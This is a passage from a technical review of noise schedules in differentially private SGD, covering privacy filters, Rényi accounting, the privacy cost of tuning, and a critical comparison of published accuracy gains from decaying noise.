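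3. Add Laplace noise to each of the 20 losses and pick the candidate with the lowest noisy loss.
4. If the chosen step size is above zero, update the model and start the next iteration.
5. If it is zero, multiply ρ_g by 1 + γ, measure the same gradient more accurately and return to step 2.

A choice of zero means no move appeared to reduce the loss, probably because the noise was too large relative to the gradient. The higher ρ_g also applies to later iterations, so the gradient noise never increases during the run.

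The algorithm reuses the first gradient measurement when it retries with a larger ρ_g. Suppose ρ_g rises from 0.001 to 0.0011. The first measurement has a noise variance of C²/(2·0.001) = 500C² per coordinate, and a second one, made with the additional 0.0001, has a variance of 5,000C². Averaging them with weights 10/11 and 1/11 gives a variance of about 455C², the same as a single measurement at ρ_g = 0.0011. Each retry therefore uses only the increase in ρ_g, plus the privacy budget for another search over step sizes.

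The search needs its own clipping threshold, because a record's loss can be arbitrarily large. Lee and Kifer clip each record's loss at 3. Laplace noise of scale 3/ε_s then makes the search ε_s-differentially private, which implies (ε_s²/2)-zCDP. With their default settings, ε_s is 1/120 of the total ε. For a total ε of 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁸, each search uses about 0.26% of the zCDP budget.

The search is imprecise because it uses so little of the privacy budget. At ε = 0.8, the noise on the total loss has a scale of 450, or about 0.012 per record for the roughly 39,000 training records in their census dataset. In the ten-step example above, such a search would easily detect the gain from the first step (0.157) but not the gain from the last (0.003). When noise hides the differences between the 20 candidates, the search picks a step size of zero only about once in 20 tries. The algorithm may then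 keep taking steps of almost random size instead of raising ρ_g. Lee and Kifer partly counter this by resetting the largest candidate every ten iterations to 1.1 times the largest step chosen in those ten.

The method runs until the budget is gone, so the number of steps no longer needs tuning, but the starting charges, γ, and the cap on the loss do. On the census data, values of γ above 0.2 made almost no difference, though a poor choice of starting charges reduced accuracy at ε = 0.1.

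Lee and Kifer's algorithm subtracts every charge from the remaining privacy budget and discards any result that would take the budget below zero. Their privacy proof relies on the ordinary addition rule for zCDP, which assumes that the size of each charge is known in advance, but in their algorithm that size depends on the outcome of earlier noisy searches. The charges under Yu and colleagues' validation rule also depend on earlier noisy results, even when the validation data is public, because the rule responds to the accuracy of a model trained on private records.

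### Privacy filters

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to study this problem. Suppose an analyst keeps asking questions about a dataset and getting noisy answers until one exceeds some threshold. The number of questions depends on the answers, so it isn't fixed in advance, and the usual theorems don't apply.

Rogers and colleagues' solution is a privacy filter. The analyst sets a total budget in advance, and before each computation the filter checks the privacy parameters of that computation and all earlier ones, stopping the process if the total would exceed the budget. Rogers and colleagues prove that adding up the ε values gives a valid filter. Under the advanced composition theorem, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, but they show that substituting the parameters actually used into this theorem does not always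 give a valid bound. Their corrected filter has the same growth rate but larger constants.

Rényi accounting avoids this loss. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, prove that if the per-step Rényi divergences at order α sum to at most B for every possible sequence of outputs, the whole run has a Rényi divergence of at most B at that order. Applying this at every order shows that the run satisfies ρ-zCDP if the sum of 1/(2σ_t²) never exceeds ρ, even if each σ_t depends on all the earlier models.

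*Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Lécuyer, 2021) gives a short proof. Suppose there are three steps, where the charge ρ_2 depends on the output of step 1 and ρ_3 depends on both earlier outputs. The Rényi divergence is defined by an average of a product with one factor per step. The factor for step t, averaged over that step's noise, is at most e^((α−1)ρ_t).

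The filter guarantees that ρ_3 is at most B − ρ_1 − ρ_2, so the factor for step 3 is at most e^((α−1)(B−ρ_1−ρ_2)). Multiplying this bound by the factor for step 2 cancels ρ_2 and leaves e^((α−1)(B−ρ_1)). This is the same for every output of step 1, so it does not depend on how the trainer chose ρ_2. Multiplying by the factor for step 1 cancels ρ_1 and leaves e^((α−1)B).

This theorem supplies the argument needed for Lee and Kifer's algorithm and the validation rule, which both stop when the zCDP budget runs out. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem to steps whose privacy guarantee may fail with a small probability. It also derives an (ε, δ) filter that matches advanced composition, including the constants.

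With a valid filter, a trainer can look at every noisy model so far before choosing the next noise multiplier, clipping threshold or batch size. The trainer can also save budget for a few accurate final steps. But the guarantee is for the full budget even if the run stops early. Claiming only the amount used requires a privacy odometer, which gives a running bound on the privacy loss that holds whenever the trainer stops. Rogers and colleagues prove that an odometer's bound must sometimes be looser than a filter's. Before using the training loss or the true gradient norm to make these choices, the trainer has to add noise to it and count the resulting privacy loss toward the budget.

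### Filters for random batches

Lécuyer's filter also works for randomly sampled batches, which plain zCDP handles badly. It tracks the Rényi divergence at many orders at once. At order α, the total divergence may reach ε − ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). For ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that limit is 0.72 at order 10 and 1.39 at order 20. The next step can run if the total is within its limit for at least one order. The resulting ε is the same as Rényi accounting would give for a schedule fixed in advance. Lécuyer used this filter to adjust the noise and the batch size during training on CIFAR-10.

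The tighter numerical accountants do not extend to schedules that react to training. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) and *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) independently prove that the obvious filter can fail. That filter computes the exact privacy loss distribution of the steps taken so far and stops when it crosses the budget.

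Tran and colleagues give an example of DP-SGD with a sampling rate of 0.5. After a first step with σ ≈ 0.77, the trainer can either take two steps with σ = 0.5 or take one with σ = 10 and one with σ = 0.1. Which option helps an attacker more depends on how many false alarms the attacker will accept. Each full sequence meets the chosen budget if the trainer commits to it in advance, but the run can exceed that budget if the trainer picks between them based on the first step's output.

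These noise levels are much more extreme than those of a gradual decay. Regehr and colleagues also prove that the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only polylogarithmically in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. Even so, a trainer who wants to state a definite ε has to use one of the valid filters.

When batches are known or disjoint, an exact filter exists. Without sampling, Gaussian steps differ only in their noise multiplier, so a step with less noise always reveals more. Koskela and colleagues proved in 2023 that if the sum of 1/σ_t² never exceeds μ², the run reveals no more than a single Gaussian comparison with parameter μ. The budget in the worked example, ρ = 0.78125, corresponds to μ = 1.25, which gives ε ≈ 5.68 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 6.78 from the zCDP conversion.

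When batches are drawn at random and kept secret, a schedule that reacts to training needs Rényi accounting to have a proven guarantee, while a schedule fixed in advance can use a numerical accountant. The fixed schedule can train with less noise at the same ε, so the reactive one has to gain enough from adapting to offset its extra noise. Tran and colleagues propose a filter based on the central limit theorem that would narrow this gap in noise, but it underestimates the privacy loss at realistic sampling rates.

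### The cost of trying several schedules

DP-SGD with constant noise already requires choosing a learning rate, clipping threshold, batch size and run length, and decay adds at least one more setting, such as k or f. Du and colleagues tried eight values of f, from 0.1 to 0.8, and the same eight values for the decay of the clipping threshold. Trying every combination would take 64 runs. Calibration ensures that each run meets the budget by itself, but choosing the best run by its accuracy on private data uses the results of all of them.

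Yu and colleagues point out that testing several candidate schedules can multiply the privacy loss by the number of runs. Eight runs at ρ = 0.78125 each add up to ρ = 6.25, which raises ε from 6.78 to 23.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. To keep the total at 0.78125, each run would need 2.8 times as much noise.

One suggested alternative is to split the data. To compare eight schedules, the trainer divides the records into nine equal parts, trains one model with each schedule on its own part, and counts each model's errors z_i on the ninth. The trainer then picks schedule i with probability proportional to e^(−ε·z_i/2), which uses ε²/2 of the zCDP budget. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, this is 0.005, and a schedule that makes 67 fewer errors than another on the 6,667 images in the ninth part (one percentage point) is about 28 times as likely to be picked.

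The 0.005 of privacy budget covers only the choice of schedule. The eight trial models also have to be private, because a record could otherwise change its model's error count by any amount. Since each record enters only one trial, the trials together use as much privacy budget as one run, but training a final model on all the data uses more. Each trial also uses a ninth of the data, and in the quadratic example decay helped less on smaller datasets, so the schedule that wins on a small part may not be the best for the full dataset.

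*Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) analyses a method that uses all the data in every trial. The trainer draws a secret random number of trials, picks a candidate schedule at random for each, and releases only the best model. If the number of trials follows a geometric distribution with a mean of eight and each run has ρ = 0.78125, the paper's bound gives ε ≈ 10.8. This is well below the 23.2 for eight separately counted runs, but 60% higher than for a single run. Each model must be scored on public data or as part of the private run.

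Biccari and Song prove a general rule for choosing a schedule before training. If the selection procedure satisfies ρ_sel-zCDP and always returns a schedule with a total privacy budget of at most ρ_max, releasing the schedule and the trained model together satisfies (ρ_sel + ρ_max)-zCDP. The training run has to use fresh noise. Using a tenth of the budget for selection raises every noise multiplier by 5.4%. For selection to help, the chosen schedule has to improve accuracy by more than this extra noise reduces it.

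### Designing a schedule on public data

Choosing the schedule using only public or synthetic data spends no privacy budget. Because the schedule is fixed before private training starts, the trainer doesn't need a privacy filter and can use any accountant that allows the noise to vary. Hong and colleagues mention earlier work that transferred schedules from auxiliary datasets in this way.

Biccari and Song compute the whole schedule without assuming a decay formula. They begin with a design model that stands in for the private training run. It consists of a starting point, a gradient function, the learning rates, the sensitivity bounds and a final loss. The gradient function can come from public or synthetic data. They then look for the per-step privacy budgets ρ_t that minimise the expected squared distance between the noisy and noise-free final models.

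The search starts from a set of charges that add up to the budget and repeats three operations.

1. Simulate the design run with Gaussian noise at the levels those charges allow.
2. Work backwards through the simulated run to find how the final error would change if each charge rose slightly. One backward pass gives the answer for every step.
3. Multiply each charge by a factor that is larger where extra budget would reduce the error more, then rescale the charges so that they add up to the budget again.

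Multiplying the charges suits the problem better than adding to them. An increase of 0.001 halves the noise variance of a step whose charge is 0.001, but reduces it by only 1% for a step whose charge is 0.1. The method also sets a minimum charge for every step, because a charge of zero would require infinite noise.

The design model assumes that each step uses 1/(2σ_t²) of the privacy budget, which ignores the extra privacy from secret random batches. A trainer who samples batches at random could keep the shape of the computed schedule and find the starting noise by binary search, as in Du and colleagues' method. At noise multipliers near 1 or below, the noise would then fall more steeply than is optimal.

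A poor design model does not weaken the privacy guarantee if it is built without the private records, because the privacy losses of the individual steps still add up to the budget. It can, however, make the schedule worse for the private task. Biccari and Song bound how much worse in terms of the difference between the design run and the real one, but a trainer cannot measure that difference exactly without using the private data.

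## How large are the gains reported over constant noise?

The papers that introduced decaying noise for neural networks, published between 2019 and 2023, report test accuracy up to 4.6 percentage points higher than with constant noise. Most of the larger gains come from comparisons that also changed something else, usually the length of the run or the clipping. When only the noise schedule changed and both runs had the same number of steps, the typical gain was about half a point and the largest was 1.6 points. These experiments mostly used small networks on standard benchmarks.

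### Shorter training and decay on MNIST

Yu and colleagues tested their five schedules on a small network that recognises MNIST digits. Noisy principal component analysis reduces each image to 60 numbers, which then pass through one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They clipped each layer's gradient to a norm of 4 and kept the learning rate at 0.05. The constant-noise run from the worked budget (σ = 8 for 100 epochs, ρ = 0.78125) reached a test accuracy of 91.9%. The decaying schedules reached between 92.9% and 93.2%, and the same network trained without privacy reached 97.0%.

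The decaying runs were also shorter, lasting 31 to 71 epochs. To separate the effect of decaying noise from that of shorter training, Yu and colleagues also trained with constant noise for the same number of epochs as each decaying schedule, lowering σ so that each run still used the whole privacy budget.

| Schedule | Epochs | Test accuracy, decaying noise | Test accuracy, constant noise, same epochs | Points gained from the shorter run | Points gained from decay |
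|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 38 | 93.1% | 92.5% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Step | 31 | 92.9% | 92.5% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Exponential | 71 | 92.9% | 92.5% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Polynomial | 44 | 93.2% | 92.9% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Validation-based | 64 | 93.0% | 92.6% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The five schedules improve accuracy by an average of 1.1 points, 0.7 from shorter training and 0.4 from decay. Shorter training helps because the network learns most of what it can in the first few dozen epochs. Without privacy, cutting the run from 100 epochs to 31 lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. With privacy, the same cut lets the constant noise multiplier drop from 8 to 4.45, and accuracy rises by 0.6 points.

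Yu and colleagues say their schedules close 20% to 30% of the gap between constant noise and training without privacy. Decay alone closes only 6% to 12%. Decay gained more on the training images, where it beat constant-noise runs of the same length by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

A difference of 0.4 points is 40 test images out of 10,000, and accuracy varies from run to run, but the direction of the effect is well supported. When Yu and colleagues repeated the runs ten times, the decaying schedules consistently beat the 100-epoch baseline. They also compared the four fixed formulas with constant noise at matched lengths up to 100 epochs, averaging five runs each. Every formula beat constant noise at every length, and none of the four was consistently the best. In the main experiment, the decaying runs were at a slight disadvantage because their settings left between 1% and 13% of the privacy budget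 unused, while the constant runs of the same length used all of it.

These matched runs don't show how the benefit of decay depends on the length of training, because every schedule started at σ = 10 and shorter runs had to decay more steeply to use their privacy budget. The exponential schedule falls from 10 to about 2.8 over 30 epochs, but only to about 6.7 over 100. Accuracy peaked at 50 or 60 epochs, and at 100 epochs the decaying schedules were close to constant noise.

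Another test kept the length at 60 epochs and varied the starting noise multiplier from 7 to 20. The noise decayed exponentially, from 7 to about 5.5 in the mildest schedule and from 20 to about 3.2 in the steepest. Constant noise would have σ = 6.2. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as the starting multiplier rose, so in this network a mild decay did at least as well as a steep one.

Yu and colleagues report k = 0.2 as the best value for exponential decay from σ = 10, but at that rate the privacy budget lasts only ten epochs, and in their other results the best training length is 50 or 60 epochs. The figure may be a misprint for 0.02, which would make the budget last 49 epochs.

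### Tumour records and CIFAR-10

Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier on records of breast tumours, with nine features per patient. The classifier had three small hidden layers, and each training step used all 560 training records. The constant-noise run had σ = 25 for 500 epochs, which corresponds to ρ = 0.4. The exponential schedule started at σ = 30 and fell by 0.1% per epoch. At the same budget it lasts about 446 epochs and ends near σ = 19, so the two runs were similar in length.

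Test accuracy was about 3 points higher with the exponential schedule than with constant noise, which closed 70% of the gap to training without privacy. This is the largest gain in any of the papers from a schedule that changed little apart from the noise, but the test set had only 123 patients, so 3 points is about four patients. For a model that is right about 92% of the time, accuracy on a random sample of 123 patients has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

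The validation-based schedule gained 1.8 points on the same task, or about two patients. It started at σ = 35 and could lower the noise by only 1% every 50 epochs, so the budget lasted between 830 and 980 epochs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the gain came mainly from training longer with more noise at each step. On MNIST, training for less time with less noise had helped. The best run length clearly depends on the task, so a constant-noise run of arbitrary length is a weak baseline because it may be too short or too long.

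The experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, used an image network pre-trained on public data, and only a new hidden layer and the output layer were trained privately. The baseline ran for 200 epochs at σ = 8, which corresponds to a privacy budget of ρ = 1.5625. The exponential schedule started at σ = 6, which allows only about 101 epochs, and σ was still at least 5.4 at the end. A constant-noise run of the same length and budget would have σ = 5.7. The reported gain of 2 points therefore comes almost entirely from halving the length of the run.

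The validation-based schedule for CIFAR-10 added almost the same noise as the exponential one. It also started at σ = 6, could not fall below about 5.4 and lasted between 102 and 112 epochs. Its reported gain was 4 points, compared with 2 for the exponential schedule. With noise this similar, much of the difference is probably random variation between runs. That variation would then be about as large as the exponential schedule's gain.

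### Each method at its own best length

Comparing runs of the same length can also understate the benefit of decay, because less noise late in training makes a longer run worthwhile. In the quadratic example above, the best length was 44 steps for decaying noise and 28 for constant noise. Hong and colleagues therefore searched for the best length separately for each method, trying values from 50 to 150 steps, and averaged results over 100 repetitions.

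Their task was much smaller than full MNIST, with a subset of only 1,000 images. To compare schedules, they used only the digits 3 and 5 and varied the number of images. The network again had one hidden layer of 1,000 units on top of 60 compressed inputs, with a clipping threshold of 4 and a learning rate of 0.1. The budget was ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁸, or ρ ≈ 0.196, which requires a constant noise multiplier between about 11 and 20, depending on the length of training. With 1,000 images, the noise on the average gradient then has a norm roughly three to five times the clipping threshold.

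Hong and colleagues measured the influence of each step by retraining the network. Influence grew roughly exponentially towards the end of the run, as their theory predicts for simpler losses, so they used exponential decay. They estimated the decay rate on synthetic Gaussian data with as many records as the private dataset, and chose the settings for constant noise on the same data. Both methods were therefore tuned in the same way, and the private images did not affect the choice of schedule. However, the privacy budget did not include the privacy loss from searching for the best run length.

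As the number of training images grew, exponential decay gave lower training loss and higher test accuracy than constant noise. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that decay helps more on larger datasets. Hong and colleagues published the comparison only as a graph, so it supports the direction of the effect but not a specific size. They took the learning rate from training without noise and did not tune it for private training under either schedule.

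### Noise decay and clipping decay tested separately

Du and colleagues provide the most detailed results, because they tested noise decay and a falling clipping threshold both separately and together. They ran seven experiments at several privacy levels, which gives 24 comparisons with constant noise and a constant threshold:

- a small convolutional network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in ten classes;
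- a small network that classifies film reviews from the IMDB dataset as positive or negative;
- a recurrent network that guesses which of 18 countries a person's name comes from;
- federated learning on 250,000 and on 500,000 distorted versions of MNIST digits, with as many simulated clients as images;
- VGG-11, a larger image network, trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays.

Within each comparison, all methods had the same privacy budget, calculated with the central-limit formula, and the same number of steps, for example 5,000 on MNIST. The table gives the results at the strictest privacy level for each task, with gains in percentage points.

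| Task | ε | Accuracy, constant noise and threshold | Gain, noise decay | Gain, clipping decay | Gain, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 91.18% | 0.49 | 2.77 | 3.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.4 | 76.77% | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| Film reviews | 0.5 | 63.62% | 1.30 | 1.82 | 2.01 |
| Names | 1 | 62.71% | 1.39 | 3.95 | 4.59 |
| Federated, 250,000 images | 0.1 | 93.47% | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Federated, 500,000 images | 0.1 | 94.82% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.06 |
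| Chest X-rays | 0.5 | 92.24% | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.06 |

Across 24 comparisons, noise decay alone changed accuracy by −0.04 to +1.64 points, with a median gain of 0.5. It helped in all but one case. Clipping decay alone had a median gain of 0.8 points and a maximum of 3.95, and it did better than noise decay in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Decaying both had a median gain of 1.1 points and a maximum of 4.59.

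The gain reported for the combined method is therefore a poor measure of the gain from noise decay. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the combined method removes 36% of the errors made with constant noise, but noise decay alone removes less than 6%. Adding noise decay to a run that already uses clipping decay raises accuracy by 0.33 points on average.

Du and colleagues conclude that their method helps more when privacy is stricter. For the combined method, the gain was largest at the smallest ε in six of the seven experiments, but for noise decay alone this was true in only four. On the names task, the gain from noise decay alone stayed between 1.35 and 1.64 points from ε = 1 to ε = 8, and on the X-rays it rose slightly as ε increased.

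Noise decay helped in every case except the film-review task at ε = 9, the largest budget tested on that task. This fits the accounting, which penalises low-noise steps under random sampling. But the names task still gained 1.35 points at ε = 8, so ε alone doesn't determine whether decay helps.

Part of these gains may come from searching over eight noise decay rates and, for the combined method, 64 combinations of settings, whereas a constant run has no decay rate to choose. If all the settings were equally good and their measured accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of eight would be about 0.4 points above the average, and the best of 64 about 0.7 points above it. This could explain much of a typical half-point gain from noise decay, but not the 2 or 3 points from clipping decay. However, Du and colleagues found that accuracy improved over a wide range of decay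 rates, which makes a purely lucky choice less likely.

Du and colleagues compared the falling clipping threshold with a single constant threshold on each task (1.5 on MNIST, for example). Some of the gain from clipping decay may therefore come from the constant threshold being too high.

The central-limit formula is inaccurate at low noise, but this matters little on MNIST at ε = 0.4, where the formula gives a constant σ between 2.6 and 2.9. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST accuracies are averages over five runs.

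### Large gains from step decay

In *DP-SGD-Global-Adapt-V2-S*, a renamed revision of the *Auto DP-SGD* paper, Chilukoti, Hossen and colleagues (2023) report a gain of about 3 points on a pre-trained network. They halved the noise variance every ten epochs and also changed the clipping. Their clipping rule multiplies every gradient below an upper threshold by the ratio of a lower threshold to the upper one, and shrinks longer gradients to about the lower threshold. The upper threshold also halves every ten epochs, so small gradients count for more late in training.

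They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and fine-tuned pre-trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every run lasted 100 epochs with batches of 64. At a stated ε of 1, accuracy rose from 98.02% to 98.98% on MNIST, from 94.30% to 94.95% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.75% to 79.83% on CIFAR-100. These are gains of 0.96, 0.65 and 3.08 points. The abstract's figures of 0.98%, 0.68% and 4.01% are relative increases over the best competing method. At ε = 10 the gains were smaller, between 0.10 and 0.43 points.

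Step decay was the only one of their noise schedules that helped. They also tested time-based decay and "linear" decay, which despite its name lowers the variance exponentially, by 1% per epoch. Both used the same new clipping rule. At ε = 1, both were worse than ordinary DP-SGD on all three datasets, by 0.02 to 0.21 points. Across all five privacy levels, the two schedules beat DP-SGD in 3 of 30 comparisons, tied in 7 and did worse in 20.

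An error in the privacy accounting appears to explain this contrast. Chilukoti and colleagues use truncated zCDP and add one privacy-loss term per epoch. But with batches of 64, an MNIST epoch has about 938 steps, and under random sampling every step uses some of the privacy budget. Their rule therefore sets the noise far too low for every schedule calibrated with it. For constant noise at ε = 1, it gives σ ≈ 0.19, whereas the central-limit formula requires about 1.4.

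There seems to be a second error for step decay. The noise stays constant between drops, so if it drops every ten epochs, those ten epochs should use ten times the budget of one. Chilukoti and colleagues list starting noise multipliers for drops every 5, 10, 20, 25 and 50 epochs, which run from 8.68 down to 0.0046. All five match, to within 1%, a calculation that divides the budget used in one epoch by the number of epochs between drops instead of multiplying by it. With drops every ten epochs, this understates the budget used by a further factor of 100.

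As a result, the step-decay run at ε = 1 starts at σ ≈ 0.192 and ends near 0.008, while a constant run under the same per-epoch rule has σ ≈ 0.19 throughout. The two runs have almost the same noise for the first ten epochs, and after that the step-decay run has less, so they cannot have the same privacy loss. The step-decay run is close to training without privacy noise, which explains why its accuracy at ε = 1 is within 0.6 points of non-private training on all three datasets.

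Chilukoti and colleagues observe that linear and time-based decay add more noise than a constant schedule for about the first 50 epochs, and they recommend choosing a schedule by plotting its noise against the constant level before training. But a decaying schedule needs that extra early noise to stay within its privacy budget, so their test favours schedules that exceed the budget.

A test of run length on MNIST supports the same conclusion. At a stated ε of 1, their method reached 99.22% accuracy in 10 epochs and 99.00% in 100. If the noise was set to drop every 10 epochs, as in the main experiments, the 10-epoch run never lowered its noise.

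The same doubt applies to the gains they report for rare classes. They trained on thermal images from a metal 3D-printing process, where only 70 of 1,564 images show a defect, and tested on 22 defective images. At a stated ε of 1, ordinary DP-SGD found 1 of the 22 and their method found 12. At ε = 10 their method found 19, one more than the model trained without privacy. Strongly private training usually does worse on rare classes, because the noise easily hides the clipped gradients of a few examples.

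### Reported gains by task

The table gives each gain over constant noise in percentage points of test accuracy. Yu and colleagues' privacy budgets for the tumour and CIFAR-10 tasks, and the lengths of their decaying-noise runs, are derived from the published settings.

| Task | Source | Budget | Gain, noise decay alone | Gain, noise decay with changed clipping | Equal-length comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
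| MNIST, against 100 epochs | Yu and colleagues | ρ = 0.78 | 1.0 to 1.3 | Not tested | No: 31 to 71 epochs against 100 |
| MNIST, matched epochs | Yu and colleagues | ρ = 0.78 | 0.3 to 0.6 | Not tested | Yes |
| Breast tumours, exponential decay | Yu and colleagues | ρ = 0.40 | About 3 | Not tested | Nearly: 446 epochs against 500 |
| Breast tumours, validation-based decay | Yu and colleagues | ρ = 0.40 | About 1.8 | Not tested | No: at least 830 epochs against 500 |
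| CIFAR-10, pre-trained network | Yu and colleagues | ρ = 1.56 | About 2 and 4 | Not tested | No: about half the length |
| MNIST digits 3 and 5 | Hong and colleagues | ε = 4 | Positive, no figure given | Not tested | No: each method at its best length |
| MNIST | Du and colleagues | ε = 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Yes |
| Fashion-MNIST | Du and colleagues | ε = 0.4 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.3 to 2.8 | Yes |
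| Film reviews | Du and colleagues | ε = 0.5 to 9 | 0.0 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 2.0 | Yes |
| Names | Du and colleagues | ε = 1 to 8 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.6 to 4.6 | Yes |
| Federated MNIST variants | Du and colleagues | ε = 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 | Yes |
| Chest X-rays | Du and colleagues | ε = 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.1 | Yes |
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, linear and time-based decay | Chilukoti and colleagues | Stated ε = 1 | Not tested | −0.2 to 0.0 | Yes |
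| MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, step decay | Chilukoti and colleagues | Stated ε = 1 | Not tested | 1.0, 0.7 and 3.1 | Same length, but a much larger true budget |

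## Does decaying noise beat a well-tuned constant-noise run?

No published experiment shows that decaying noise beats a well-tuned constant-noise run. In the equal-length tests above, decay typically added about half a percentage point of accuracy, but the constant-noise runs may not have used the best length, batch size or learning rate. The most careful study so far, by Biccari and Song, computed near-optimal noise schedules and improved accuracy with them in one task, where the learning rate jumped upwards partway through training. A one-line rule based on the learning rate did equally well. The researchers who train the largest private models keep the noise multiplier constant.

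### What a fair test holds equal

The decaying-noise and constant-noise runs have to meet the same (ε, δ) under the same definition of neighbouring datasets, and both should use the whole budget. The same accountant should compute the privacy loss of both runs from the noise multipliers used in each. The accountant has to be reliable at the lowest noise level in either run, where the central-limit formula may not be.

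Both runs should use a constant clipping threshold, tuned separately for each run. A decreasing threshold should be tested separately, because it usually raised accuracy more than decaying noise did in Du and colleagues' experiments.

The learning rate is harder to match. Lowering it during training can have the same effect as decaying the noise, and in the quadratic example doing both worked worse than doing either alone. The experimenter therefore needs to tune the learning-rate schedule and batch size separately for each noise schedule. The experimenter also needs to compare the methods at equal run lengths, to isolate the effect of decay, and at each method's best run length, to see whether decay helps in practice.

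Both methods should also get the same amount of tuning. If the decaying run is the best of eight decay rates, the constant run should get eight extra trials, for example on the learning rate. Trials on private data use privacy budget, so a study should count that budget for both methods or for neither.

Detecting small gains also requires repeated runs. If accuracy varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, which is just precise enough to detect a gain of half a point.

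### An experiment with computed schedules

Biccari and Song meet several of these conditions. They compare schedules with the same total charge, number of steps, clipping rule and learning rates. They run each comparison with ten random seeds, and the schedules share the same starting weights, batches and underlying random draws within each seed, so chance affects them almost equally. For Fashion-MNIST, each seed assigns 8,000 images to private training, 12,000 to a public pool and 3,000 to testing. They search for the best schedule using only public images and fix it before private training starts.

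The budgets are ρ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 under replace-one neighbours, which correspond to ε from about 3.6 to 7.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The accounting ignores the privacy amplification from random batches, so the runs are very noisy. For the Fashion-MNIST network at ρ = 0.25, constant noise over 45 steps needs a multiplier of about 19, which gives the noise on the average gradient a norm eight times the clipping threshold. The 45 steps cover little more than one pass through the private images, so if the batches in each pass were disjoint, no image would enter more than two steps and a multiplier of 4 would be enough. The comparison between schedules is still fair, but a practitioner with this budget would train with much less noise.

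The table shows how much the computed schedule reduces their main measure, the squared distance to the noise-free final model, compared with constant noise.

| Task | Trained parameters | Steps | Learning rate | Best noise multiplier during the run | Cut in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on synthetic tabular data | 64 | 60 | 0.18 | Falls slightly | 1.0% to 1.8% |
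| Fashion-MNIST network | 6,634 | 45 | 0.15 | Almost constant | Under 0.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST network with a learning-rate restart | 6,634 | 45 | 0.02, then 0.075 | Drops by about half | About 27% |
| Small classifier on frozen Fashion-MNIST features | 86 | 120 | 1 | Rises in both published examples | 4.3% at ρ = 0.25, 7.7% at ρ = 0.5 |

In the tabular task, the best schedule decays the noise, as the contraction argument predicts, but only mildly. Steps in the last third of the run use on average 1.26 to 1.36 times as much of the privacy budget as steps in the first third, so the noise multiplier is only 11% to 14% lower. When noise error is inversely proportional to the budget, as in the quadratic example, cutting that error by 1.8% helps no more than increasing the budget by 1.8%. For the Fashion-MNIST network at a constant learning rate, the best schedule keeps the noise practically constant.

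### The learning-rate restart

The large gain comes from the task in which the learning rate rises from 0.02 to 0.075 after 25 of the 45 steps. The computed schedule cuts the squared distance by 27.45%, and giving each step a share of the privacy budget proportional to its learning rate cuts it by 27.47% without any optimisation.

The learning rates alone explain the size of this gain. Suppose later steps remove none of the noise from earlier ones. The influence of step t is then proportional to η_t², so by the square-root law the best share of the privacy budget for step t is proportional to η_t. For a fixed budget, constant noise leaves an error proportional to T·Σ η_t², and the best schedule leaves an error proportional to (Σ η_t)². With 25 steps at 0.02 and 20 steps at 0.075, these are 5.51 and 4.00, so the best schedule should reduce the error by 27.4%, which is almost exactly the reduction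 in the experiment.

Early noise therefore hardly faded in this task, and the contraction argument explains none of the gain. The only reason to lower the noise multiplier is that the later steps are 3.75 times as large. At ρ = 0.25, the proportional rule uses a multiplier of about 28 for the first 25 steps and 15 for the other 20.

A tuned baseline could probably get the same benefit by dropping the restart. A constant learning rate of 0.044 over 45 steps has the same sum, 2.0, and also gives T·Σ η_t² = 4.00. By this calculation, constant noise with a constant learning rate leaves as little noise in the final model as the optimised schedule does with the restart. Even without noise, the two learning-rate schedules might produce slightly different models, so only an experiment could settle the effect on accuracy. Biccari and Song fixed the learning rates and run length in advance and did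 not tune them for constant noise.

The restart task is also where they report better predictions. At ρ = 0.25, average test accuracy rose 0.82 points, from 68.61% with constant noise to 69.43% with the computed schedule. Each average covers ten seeds with 256 noisy training runs per seed. The improvement remained statistically significant at all three budgets after a correction for twelve comparisons. The rule based on the learning rate had nearly the same accuracy.

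The gain closes about a third of the gap to the noise-free run, so the noise-free run must have reached only about 71%. With a convolutional network, Du and colleagues' constant-noise baseline reached 76.8% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.4. The small network and short run in the restart task therefore limit accuracy more than the noise does. A longer run or a better network might change which schedule works best.

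### A task that favours early spending

In the fourth task, a small classifier with random starting weights trains on features from a frozen network. The learning rate is constant, so the proportional rule gives constant noise. The computed schedule beat constant noise for all ten seeds at both budgets. Biccari and Song also tuned an exponential schedule's rate of increase or decrease on public data, and the computed schedule beat it by 3.3% at ρ = 0.5 and 2.2% at ρ = 0.25.

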